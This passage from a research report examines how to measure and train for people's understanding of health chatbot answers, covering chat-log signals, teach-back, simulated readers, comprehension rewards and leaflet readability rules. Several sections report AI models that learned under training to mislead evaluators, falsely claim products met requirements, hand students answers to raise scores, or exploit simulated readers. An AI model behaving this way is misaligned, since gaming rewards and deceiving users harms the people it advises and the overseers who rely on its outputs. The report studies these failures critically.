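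A proper study would measure health literacy with a skill test and compare the gains of people with low and high scores. It would need a large sample, because detecting a difference between the two groups' gains that is as big as the average gain takes about four times as many people as detecting the average gain itself. Half of the participants should be low-literacy readers, whom online studies rarely reach.

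## How can evidence of understanding be gathered at scale?

The experiments described so far tested readers on a few hundred texts at most. A popular chatbot writes millions of answers a day, each for a particular person, and most evaluations don't involve that person. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, covers 14 studies of chatbots that support communication with patients, 11 of which evaluated what the chatbots wrote. People in conversation check that they understand each other as they talk, which takes less effort than running an experiment.

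### How speakers check understanding

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes grounding as a process in which one person presents something and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In one example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. Alan cannot be sure that she has understood his question until she answers it.

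Speakers aim for understanding that is good enough for their current purpose. They look for positive evidence of it as well as signs of trouble, because if they looked only for trouble, they would often assume they were understood with little reason. Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds of positive evidence: an acknowledgment such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn, and continued attention, such as eye contact.

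A typed chat has no eye contact, and a user's acknowledgments can mislead. When Mittal and colleagues tested a diabetes chatbot in Kenya with simulated users, its software ended conversations after replies like "thanks", even when a safety concern was still open. In one case, the chatbot had just raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth. A user who takes a relevant next step gives better evidence of understanding than one who only acknowledges the advice. For example, if a chatbot tells someone to measure their blood sugar and they come back with a reading, they understood at least that part of the advice.

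### What a chat log can show

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence of understanding in logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. It compares these with conversations in which a person played the assistant. A language model labeled each turn, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of three researchers on a sample of 30 conversations.

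| What the user does | With a chatbot | With a person | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the assistant ("I meant JavaScript, not Python") | 18% of turns | 3% | The assistant misunderstood the user |
| Repeats the request in other words | 5% of turns | 4% | The answer missed the point |
| Asks for clarification ("What did you mean by that?") | 6% of turns | 3% | The user did not understand the answer |
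| Starts again within 30 minutes | 10.7% of sessions | Not measured | The conversation failed for some reason |

Only the third signal points directly to failed comprehension. Follow-up questions are harder to classify. Shaikh and colleagues count them as a sign of understanding because they build on the assistant's answer, but someone who asks which painkillers are "anti-inflammatory" may be confused.

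Chatbots rarely checked their own understanding. They asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and in 45% they gave more than the user had asked for. The researchers also tested seven models on opening requests from WildChat. The models responded appropriately 96% of the time when no question was needed, but when the test called for a question, they asked a suitable one only 2% of the time. That last figure may be too harsh, because a program decided which requests called for a question, and it predicted users' next moves only modestly better than chance. The models are also old, and newer assistants ask clarifying questions more often. Even so, clarifying questions only check whether the chatbot has understood the request, so they can't show whether the person understands the answer.

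Conversations most commonly end with the user not replying, which is also the hardest ending to interpret. The user may have understood the answer, misunderstood it without noticing, given up, or left for the hospital.

### When fewer corrections are a bad sign

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on what people do after a chatbot asks clarifying questions. In it, 180 adults each faced three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation, while a list of requirements stayed on the screen. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and everyone then read a prepared answer of about 200 words. One of the three answers met every requirement, and each of the other two broke one, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

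| Result | No clarifying questions | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Answers that led to a written request | 54% | 40% |
| Average time spent reading an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

A chat log would make the clarifying questions look more successful than they were, because it would show happier users and fewer corrections. Part of the improvement was real, since users made fewer requests to change an answer to suit their preferences. But they also accepted more faulty answers, especially when the fault concerned something the chatbot had asked about (60%, compared with 43% for other faults).

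Participants rated answers that broke a requirement only 0.35 points less useful, on a seven-point scale, than answers that met every requirement. Participants' average ratings had a standard deviation of about one point, so one person's rating of a faulty answer would be lower than another person's rating of a correct one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The experiment measured whether people checked the answer against the requirements more than whether they understood it, since someone can understand both without comparing them. The decisions were also imaginary. Clarifying questions are still worth asking because they helped Google's symptom chatbot reach better diagnoses, but a developer should not take the lack of complaints afterward as evidence that users understood the answer.

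### Four other sources of evidence

Developers can collect better evidence than logs provide, at different costs.

| Source | Cost | Main bias | Privacy | Burden on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A question inside the chat | Low, plus human checks of the scoring | Many people skip it | Replies may contain health details | Seconds to tap, longer to type |
| Questions about a person's own material | Model time and expert review | Difficulty may differ between groups | Reviewers see the material | Several minutes for a full test |
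| Follow-up on intentions or actions | Very low for a survey, higher for medical records | Few reply, and people may have good reasons not to act | Serious once replies are linked to records | A few taps or a later message |
| Simulated readers | Lowest | They may not behave like people | Low, unless built from real chats | None |

### A question inside the chat

After answering a question about a medicine, a chatbot could ask a random sample of users to explain briefly how they will take it, a check known as teach-back. The developer would score each user's first reply, and the chatbot would then correct any mistakes. Random selection matters because a feedback button mainly collects responses from people who already wanted to comment.

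Many users will not answer a question that checks their understanding. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a symptom checker with an optional survey at the end. Among people who finished an assessment, 31% of chatbot users answered the survey, compared with 6% of questionnaire users. Suppose 31% of users answer a teach-back question, and 80% of those who answer have understood the advice. The share of all users who understood could be anywhere from 25%, if nobody who skipped the question understood, to 94%, if they all did. Asking more users would not narrow that range. A developer could narrow it by choosing a random sample of the people who skipped the question and offering to pay them to take a test.

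Typing an explanation is also hard for some of the people whose understanding matters most, and many of them would find speaking easier. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* cites speech recognition error rates of 10% to 15% of words in organized clinical conversations, and argues that small errors need not change the meaning. That is reasonable for the gist of an explanation, but a program that transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty" would mark a correct dose as wrong. The chatbot should therefore repeat any numbers and ask the person to confirm them.

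A chatbot should not test the understanding of someone who has just described chest pain. But excluding emergencies from these tests leaves out the cases where misunderstanding does the most harm. Developers would have to study those cases another way, such as by testing volunteers on written scenarios.

### Questions about a person's own material

A fixed test cannot cover material that differs for every user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had a language model write questions about the code each participant had just produced. They randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with one of two AI tools. One was an agent that edited the code directly. The other was a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

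The students had up to 50 minutes for the first task. They then answered up to 12 questions about their code, seeing only the extracts included in the questions. After that, they had 20 minutes to add features with help only from the limited chatbot. They did not know beforehand about the questions or the second task.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored lower on most questions about their code.

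| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements are in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two versions is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% |

Across the four question types, the agent group averaged about 67% and the chatbot group 84%. The largest gap was in recognizing one's own code, which favors people who typed it. The gap on questions about what a piece of code was for is better evidence of weaker understanding. The two groups were almost equal on questions about the effects of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but a score of 75% leaves plenty of room for a difference. The agent clearly reduced students' knowledge of what their code contained and what it was for, but its effect on their ability to predict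 what the code would do is less certain.

The two groups did about equally well when adding features. Using a statistical model to separate the possible causes, the researchers estimated that the agent's better starting code raised scores by about 18 percentage points and the students' weaker comprehension lowered them by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the comparison of test scores because the researchers did not assign comprehension at random.

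Generated questions need checking, so the researchers tested theirs. Two students who had not seen the code answered 38% of a set of pilot questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away. In the main study, 94% to 100% of the recall questions passed checks of their answers. All 40 of the questions the researchers reviewed about what the code did had correct answers, though one used the wrong piece of code. They found no clear difference in difficulty between the groups' questions. The comprehension gap remained after adjusting for how well students had completed the first task.

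Students' ratings of their own understanding were more informative here than in the studies of summaries, perhaps because the students had spent up to 50 minutes with the code. The ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. Students who used the agent reported weaker understanding but still preferred it, so a developer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the tool that left students knowing less about their own code.

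Among the 27 students who used the agent, those who approved edits one file at a time averaged 78% on comprehension, while those who accepted edits by sending their next request averaged 62%. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, and the sample was small, so approval behavior needs further testing before anyone relies on it as a sign of understanding.

The same method could work for medical advice. Clinicians could write question templates, and a model could fill in the drug and dose from the answer each person received. Few users would answer 12 questions, so a developer could ask each person one, chosen at random, and combine the results across thousands of people.

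### What people say they will do next

Marecka and colleagues, who work for or with the symptom checker's maker, Infermedica, analyzed 116,890 assessments completed from January to August 2025. Users chose either the questionnaire or the chatbot, which both used the same medical reasoning software and recommended one of five levels of care. An optional survey then asked users what they planned to do.

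| Advice | Chatbot users who planned to follow it | Questionnaire users who planned to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Care for yourself at home | 85% | 62% |
| See a doctor | 28% | 32% |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | 31% | 33% |
| Go to the emergency room | 24% | 11% |
| Call an ambulance | 12% | 5% |

These figures cannot show that the chatbot explained its advice better. People chose their own tool, and only 54% of those who started with the chatbot finished, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. The survey covers about 17% of everyone who started with the chatbot and 4% of everyone who started the questionnaire.

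The figures are also weak evidence of comprehension. Most people who were told to call an ambulance did not plan to, but many probably understood the advice. They may have disagreed, worried about the cost or planned to get a lift. No clinician reviewed the individual assessments, so some people may have been right to disagree.

This kind of survey would be much more useful if the tool asked people what it had advised before asking what they plan to do. If the advice was to call an ambulance, someone who recalls that but plans to wait has understood and decided otherwise, while someone who answers "see a doctor this week" has misunderstood or forgotten. The tool could also message people two days later to ask what they did, though even fewer would reply. Checking medical records would be more reliable, but it would require consent and much stronger privacy protection than Infermedica's anonymous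 logs do.

### Simulated readers

Language models can play the part of users cheaply and in many tests. Mittal and colleagues completed each round of testing with simulated users in a few hours, and estimate that the same work would have taken weeks by hand. The tests exposed a dangerous failure: chatbots correctly identified an emergency, then backed down when the user played down the symptoms. In Kenya, the chatbot initially kept to its warning in only 2 of 9 such cases, but did so in all of them after the team's changes. Local experts judged the simulated users realistic, but nobody measured how closely they matched real ones. That matters less for finding faults, because telling a pregnant woman that her bleeding is not a problem is a failure whether the user is real or simulated.

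Comprehension is harder to measure by simulation. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had eight models explain hospital discharge plans to simulated patients in 320 cases. Llama 3.3 played all the patients, who had different personalities and levels of education and health literacy. After each conversation, the patient answered up to six open questions about the plan. Patients taught by GPT-5.5, the best of the eight, scored 0.72 out of 1, and those taught by GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.59, although a language model grader gave both models at least 4.87 out of 5 for clarity.

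Two physicians talked with 48 of the simulated patients to judge whether they were believable, but this does not show whether their answers match those of real patients. The simulated patients also had the whole conversation available when they answered, while a real patient would have to remember it. Jang and colleagues call the score a proxy and recommend the benchmark only as a screening step before tests with people.

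In direct comparisons, simulated users have mostly been poor matches for real people, as the simulated patients were in the Oxford study. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents to complete tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than people did, and more capable models did not reliably produce more realistic users. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

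*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (Rong, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison because it used a real comprehension test. In an earlier study, 63 students and professional programmers had answered questions about short pieces of code, and Rong and colleagues gave the same questions to language models. The models' results matched professionals' results most closely and students' much less closely. Telling a model to answer as a student did not reliably improve the match. If the same is true of medical advice, a simulated reader will be least accurate for people who know little about medicine.

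Simulations are better at predicting averages in surveys. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments, and its predictions correlated with the real effects at about 0.85 to 0.94. But to simulate a comprehension test, a model that can answer correctly has to make the mistakes a particular reader would make.

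*PRISM-X* (2026), a study of people's preferences among chatbots, used a design that could help show where simulated users differ from real ones. One simulated user judged conversations that a real person had held, and another held its own conversations and then judged them. In a comprehension study, the first setup would test whether the simulated user reads answers as people do, and the second would also test whether it asks questions as they do.

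### A plan for checking a cheap signal

Suppose a developer wants to know how well people with low health literacy understand its chatbot's answers about medicines, and to save money by using a simulated reader. It could proceed as follows.

1. Clinicians list the facts that matter for 100 common questions and write a test question for each fact, before seeing any of the chatbot's answers.
2. The chatbot writes 10,000 answers to different versions of the 100 questions, and the simulated reader takes a one-question test on each.
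3. The developer picks 400 of these answers at random and gives each to a different person who scored low on a skill test of health literacy. These people take the same one-question tests. Recruiters find many of them in clinics instead of through online panels.
4. The developer uses the difference between the human and simulated scores on those 400 answers to correct the simulated score for all 10,000:

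estimate = simulated score on all answers + (human score − simulated score on the answers people read)

If the simulated reader scores 78% on all the answers, but on the 400 answers also tested with people it scores 80% and people score 55%, its score on those 400 is 25 points too high. Subtracting 25 from 78 gives an estimate of 53% for people on all the answers, instead of the 78% the developer would have reported without the correction.

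How much money the simulation saves depends on how well it predicts which answers people will get wrong. With the best statistical adjustment and a very large number of simulated tests, a correlation of *r* between simulated and human results reduces the number of people needed by *r*². A correlation of 0.9 would cut the number by 81%, and one of 0.5 by 25%. If the correlation were only 0.24, the average between readers' ratings of their understanding and their test scores, the cut would be 6%, and the developer might as well skip the simulation and just test people.

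The developer could also ask a small random sample of real users the clinicians' questions in the chat, to see whether people with their own worries answer them about as well as paid readers do. The developer should repeat the human test whenever the chatbot or the simulated reader changes, because the old correction may no longer apply.

Using the simulated reader to choose between two versions of the chatbot would require much more evidence. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in comprehension from 70% to 80% takes about 290 people per version if each answers one question. Checking the simulated reader's choice in 20 such comparisons would take about 11,600 people. A large company could collect this evidence over several years by running a human test with each major release.

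## Can a model be trained on comprehension instead of approval?

Developers could use comprehension tests to train chatbots as well as to check them. They could keep the usual training method and change only the label on each pair of answers, so that it records which answer people understood better instead of which one they preferred. But training pushes a chatbot toward anything that raises its score, including tricks that leave people no better informed, so the results depend heavily on exactly what developers reward.

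### Changing the label

In the preference model described earlier, the chance P that a voter picks answer A over answer B is a logistic function of the difference between the two answers' reward scores. For each vote, training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss, −log P(winner over loser). To train on comprehension, the developer would give A to one group of readers and B to another, ask both groups the same questions, and record A as the winner if its readers got more of them right. The formula stays the same, but P becomes the chance that A's readers do better on the test.

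These labels cost far more than votes, and small groups of readers often produce the wrong one. Suppose 70% of people would answer a question correctly after reading A, and 60% after reading B. With 10 readers per answer and a coin flip to settle ties, A wins only about 68% of the time. With 100 readers per answer, it wins about 93% of the time. Even at 10 readers per answer, 10,000 labeled pairs would take 200,000 readings, which is why simulated readers are appealing. A developer can also skip the comparison and use the share of readers who answer the question correctly as the reward, which distinguishes a narrow win from a large one.

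### Why correctness has to count too

In an invented example, 95% of the statements in answer A are correct and readers understand 40% of its statements. In answer B, 90% are correct and readers understand 70%. If readers understand true and false statements equally well, 38% of A's statements are both correct and understood (0.95 × 0.40), compared with 63% of B's. An expert grader would prefer A, though B conveys much more correct information to readers.

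B also leaves readers with more false beliefs, since 7% of its statements are wrong and understood, compared with 2% of A's. Let *c* be the share of statements that are correct, *u* the share that readers understand, and *h* the harm from one false belief relative to the benefit of one true one. The value of an answer is then

value = *u* × [*c* − *h*(1 − *c*)]

B is better when *h* is below 5, and A is better when it is above 5. For a question about film history, a false belief probably does about as much harm as a true one does good. For a drug dose, the harm could easily be more than five times the good. If *c* is below *h*/(1 + *h*), the part of the formula in brackets is negative, and making the answer easier to understand makes it worse. When *h* is 9, this is true of any answer that is less than 90% correct.

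An ordinary comprehension test with an answer key written by clinicians doesn't distinguish a reader who believed a false statement from one who learned nothing, because both get the question wrong. A reward could distinguish them if the test included an "I don't know" option and wrong choices lost points.

### What training on approval can do

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on approval makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators, who could read the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, 10 students had 10 minutes to judge whether a program worked. The table shows how training changed their judgments.

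| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, from people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, from public votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, from passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

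The outputs became hardly more correct. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model got better at the task and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training setup, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received no passage, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. The three researchers repeated the version based on public votes, this time using full passages and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. Accuracy stayed close to chance when they restored the cuts.

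They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other two versions, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it illustrates well what can happen when answers are rewarded without checking what is true. A comprehension reward would have the same flaw if its questions and answer key came from the chatbot's own answer.

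### Asking for feedback after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried collecting feedback after people learn how their decision turned out. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot on the preferences of a customer simulated by a larger language model. For one version, the customer judged the conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, the customer judged it after choosing a product and finding out whether it met a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television.

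The researchers then had 200 people shop with one version or the other. They scored each decision at −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
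| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both versions at first, so a developer who measured only initial satisfaction would have seen no reason to prefer either. Training on immediate feedback had led the chatbot to claim falsely that products met people's requirements. Customers who believed these claims had understood them, so a comprehension test would not have caught the problem.

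The simulated outcome has to be independent of what the chatbot told the customer, or false claims would come true in the simulation. That was easy in the shop, where a table listed every product's features. Medical outcomes are harder to simulate because someone who ignores a warning about kidney disease may come to no harm, and someone who follows good advice may still get worse.

### A chatbot rewarded for patients' test scores

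The rewards that are easiest to compute do not involve a reader, real or simulated. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) rewards explanations for their length, variety and sentence structure, all of which a model can improve without conveying anything more.

Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, came much closer to rewarding comprehension. To build NoteAid-Chatbot, which explains hospital discharge notes, they first trained a small version of Llama 3.2 on model-written conversations about 8,000 invented notes. They then had it explain 2,000 more to a simulated patient, played by GPT-4o-mini, in up to 20 turns. The simulated patient took a test on each note, and the score determined the chatbot's reward.

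The simulated patient's scores rose during this training, and the chatbot's replies became shorter. The replies' Flesch-Kincaid grade fell only slightly, from 7.6 to 7.2. The researchers suggest that long replies had confused the simulated patient.

They also report that the chatbot covered medical topics better after training, but their measure divides the number of mentions by the logarithm of the reply's length, so a shorter reply with the same number of mentions scores higher. If every reply mentions the diagnosis once, cutting the average reply from about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) to 32 would be enough to raise the score from 0.209 to 0.287, as reported. The scores therefore do not show that the chatbot told patients more, or even that it kept everything they needed.

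Only 13 students took part in the test with people. Each spent 15 minutes learning about a real discharge note through a chat, without knowing who or what was teaching them. Average comprehension was 75.0% for the four taught by an expert, 71.9% for the four taught by the chatbot and 65.0% for the five taught by other students. With groups this small, the differences could easily be due to chance. No group used the chatbot as it was before training with the comprehension reward, so the test cannot show whether that reward helped. Jang and colleagues also had no automatic check for invented facts.

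### Training for answers that people can check

OpenAI researchers had earlier trained models to write math solutions that were easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school problems. The model became more accurate, but people given 45 seconds per solution found it harder to tell whether its solutions were right.

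They then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. It used the same logistic formula as a preference model, with "correct" in place of "preferred". The larger model wrote solutions in two roles, "helpful" and "sneaky". In the sneaky role, its task was to make wrong solutions look right. In the helpful role, a solution more convincing than average gained points if it was correct and lost points if it was wrong. Any solution less convincing than average got a fixed penalty.

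After several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. But the model solved fewer problems correctly than it did when trained on correctness alone, which the researchers call a "legibility tax". Judging whether a solution is right is only part of understanding it, since a person can spot an error without being able to solve a similar problem.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided nearly all of this loss of accuracy by using separate models. A solver works out the answer, and a "translator", which is penalized for changing that answer, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator 56.9%, while a model trained similarly to OpenAI's got 22.3%. Kim and Lee used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions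 easier to check.

The same division of work could suit health advice. One model would write an accurate answer, and another would earn the comprehension reward for explaining it, with a penalty for every fact it changed or left out. Checking the explanation would be harder than in math, where a program can compare two final answers.

### Teaching to the test

A chatbot can raise test scores by telling people what to write. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a math tutor with a simulated student. The tutor's reward was the share of the student's attempts after the conversation that were correct, minus a penalty if any language-model judge found that the tutor had given away the answer or taught badly.

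| Tutor | Rise in the student's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| Trained with no penalty | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 points | 10.6% |
| Trained with a penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

The tutor with no penalty raised the student's scores the most, but it mostly handed over solutions. A moderate penalty removed most of this behavior and kept over two-thirds of the gain in scores. No real students took part, so it is unclear which tutor would teach people the most.

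Health advice often should give the answer directly, as when someone asks for the daily limit of ibuprofen and needs the number. But a model would be teaching to the test if it repeated the facts that questions usually cover and neglected the rest. Developers could make this harder by drawing questions from a large hidden pool and asking readers to apply the advice to someone the answer does not mention.

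### Leaving out the hard parts

Rewarding comprehension can lead a chatbot to drop a necessary warning, even when the test includes a question about it. Suppose a test has five questions, and one covers a complicated warning about kidney disease. Including the warning raises the share of correct answers to that question by only 10 percentage points, while the extra text distracts readers and lowers the share on each of the other four by 3 points, or 12 in total. The chatbot therefore gets a higher reward by leaving the warning out.

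If the kidney question counts five times as much as the others, including the warning gains 50 points and still loses only 12. A stricter rule would give a fixed low reward to any answer that omits an essential fact, however well people understand the rest. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tried this kind of rule for bad teaching. It reduced giveaways to 5.3%, but the student's success rate rose by only 12.6 points, so strict rules can limit how much students improve.

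### Exploiting a simulated reader

Simulated readers often match people poorly, so a chatbot trained with one may learn what works on that reader and fail with people. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this can happen. The simulated student may already know the material, pretend to be confused or learn at an unrealistic rate. It may also share biases with the model that grades it. A developer can check for prior knowledge by giving the simulated reader the test without the chatbot's answer, but checking for the other problems requires comparing the simulated reader with people.

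Kirchner and colleagues made their verifier harder to fool by retraining it each round on misleading solutions from earlier rounds. Training became unstable when the verifier was about a ten-thousandth the size of the model writing the solutions, measured by training compute. When the two were equal in size, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to check. A simulated reader may similarly need to be capable enough to learn from a good explanation, but not so capable that it understands the answer without one.

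Using several judges makes it harder to exploit the quirks of one. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues required approval from all their judges during training, then measured giveaways with a model from a different company. This helps, but different models can still share mistakes that people would not make.

Real learning outcomes are a stronger check, but few studies collect them. Of the 88 studies of AI tutors that Adak and colleagues coded, 15 trained a model specifically for tutoring, 10 measured learning in people, and only one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Adak and colleagues also describe a five-month high-school trial by Chung and colleagues (2026), in which a system learned to choose each student's next practice problem. Students who used it did better on a final exam without AI help than students who followed a fixed sequence. This is encouraging evidence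 for training on how learners perform, though the system learned which exercises to set, not how to word an explanation.

For health advice, the most informative experiment would train one chatbot on votes and an otherwise identical one on both correctness and comprehension. New readers would then answer questions not used to train either chatbot, and clinicians would check both chatbots' answers for errors and missing warnings.

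## Should a claim of helpfulness require evidence of understanding?

Developers can call a chatbot helpful based on expert grades and preference votes. Some countries set a harder standard for companies that sell medicines or financial products. Regulators there expect evidence that ordinary people understand the information that comes with a product. The rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom suggest what a similar requirement for AI could demand, and how much meeting it would prove.

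### The EU's test for medicine leaflets

Article 59(3) of EU Directive 2001/83/EC requires the leaflet in a medicine's pack to reflect consultations with the patients it is meant for, so that it is "legible, clear and easy to use". The rule covers every medicine authorized since 30 October 2005, and the company must send the results of these consultations to the regulator. The directive does not fix a method, but the European Commission's January 2009 readability guideline (copy from Kosovo's medicines agency, AKPPM, 2025) describes one that regulators accept, called user testing.

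The company decides which information is essential, such as how to take the medicine and which side effects are serious, and then writes 12 to 15 questions worded differently from the leaflet. An interviewer asks them aloud in random order, and each participant finds the relevant passage and explains it in their own words. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists cannot take part, and the company should try to include people who find written information difficult. Sherwood's *User test*, a presentation from Sweden's medicines agency, summarizes what participants must do as "find, understand, act".

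For a leaflet to pass, 90% of participants must find the information and 90% of those must understand it. That is 81% overall, which the guideline treats as 16 people out of 20. Each question must reach that mark separately, and the company may not add trivial questions to help the leaflet pass.

A new EU medicines directive enters into force on 23 December 2026, and most of its provisions apply from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The February 2026 guidance from Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED's *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), was still based on Article 59(3) and the 2009 guideline.

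### What 16 out of 20 certifies

Twenty people are enough to expose a badly confusing sentence but not to measure comprehension precisely. If 16 of 20 answer a question correctly, the true rate among all patients could be from about 58% to 92%. The table shows how often a question would pass, given the share of all patients who would answer it correctly.

| Patients who would answer correctly | Chance that at least 16 of 20 participants do |
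|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

Passing a whole set of questions is stronger evidence. If 80% of patients would answer each of 15 questions correctly, and the results for different questions were independent, the leaflet would pass all 15 only about once in a thousand attempts. At 90%, it would pass about half the time. In practice the results aren't independent, because the same 20 people answer every question, so passing all 15 is somewhat more likely than this.

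The recommended procedure also makes passing easier because testers revise the leaflet and repeat the test until a group of ten gives satisfactory results, then test ten more people and count both groups. Suppose 70% of patients would answer a question correctly and the revisions don't improve that rate. If testers keep going until at least 8 people in a group of ten answer correctly, the question will then pass about half the time, compared with 24% for a single test of 20 people.

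The pass mark also applies to each question rather than each participant. Up to four participants may fail each question, and they can be a different four each time, so a leaflet could pass a five-question test even if all 20 participants got one question wrong. It would also pass if three people who read poorly failed every question, as long as no more than one other person failed each question.

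Participants also search the leaflet for specific information because an interviewer asks for it, such as what to do about a missed dose. At home nobody asks, so a patient who never wonders about kidney disease may not notice the warning about it. A chatbot user may miss a warning for the same reason.

### Are tested leaflets understood?

Years after the rule took effect, the European Commission's own report found that leaflets were often too complex, especially for older people and those with weaker literacy, according to FDAnews' *European Commission Calls on EMA to Clarify Package Leaflets, Product Summaries*. The report drew on two studies the Commission had ordered. Drug industry associations acknowledge in a position paper (AESGP, 2024) that these studies found many shortcomings and advised revising the readability guideline.

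Leaflets might have been worse without testing, so this does not show that testing fails. The rules also leave large gaps. A company can reuse evidence from a similar leaflet, and it normally has to test in only one language. The Commission's report recommended better user testing of translations. A leaflet can also pass despite using a misleading word such as "common" for a side effect, if no test question covers how many people get it.

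Part of the problem comes from text that companies do not write, since leaflets follow an official template that sets the headings and their order. Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) argue in *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates* that the template itself needs testing, separately in each language. Their redesigned version made information easier to find. The poor results of the official leaflet design, described earlier, suggest the same problem.

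A study of another official document makes a better case for testing. The European Medicines Agency publishes summaries for the public of its decisions on new medicines, and a patient reviews each one for readability. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* reports that when researchers watched lay readers use one of these summaries, the readers had difficulty finding and understanding the key messages. The patient's review had not revealed these problems. After the researchers changed the headings, replaced technical words and split long sentences, the summary performed well.

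### The US test for drugs sold without a prescription

People can buy nonprescription drugs without a doctor explaining the label. US law treats a nonprescription drug as misbranded if an ordinary person is unlikely to read and understand the required information when buying and using it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore sometimes requires a company to test whether consumers understand the label. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) gives nonbinding recommendations for these tests.

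Before the study begins, the company chooses the messages with the most serious consequences and sets a target for each based on its medical importance. The study succeeds only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above the target. This is much stricter than the EU's approach. If the target is 80%, even 19 correct answers out of 20 would fall short. In a study of 400 people, about 84% would have to answer correctly.

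The sample must also include enough people with low literacy for their results to be reported separately. The FDA warns against using education in place of a literacy test and recommends tests such as REALM and TOFHLA.

The guidance's advice on questions would improve many tests of AI answers. A typical question describes a pregnant woman who wants to take the drug and asks whether that is okay. Since a guess has an even chance of being right, the interviewer then asks why. The guidance also advises against multiple choice when the correct answer is to talk to a doctor, because people who don't know the answer will pick that option as the responsible choice. The kidney question in the ibuprofen test described earlier has this weakness and would work better as an open question.

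FDA states that these comprehension studies do not predict what consumers will do with the drug. To find that out, a company has to run a separate study in which people use it. Similarly, if a chatbot passed a comprehension test, the result would be evidence that people understand its advice about medicines, but not that they take their medicines more safely.

### The UK rule for financial firms

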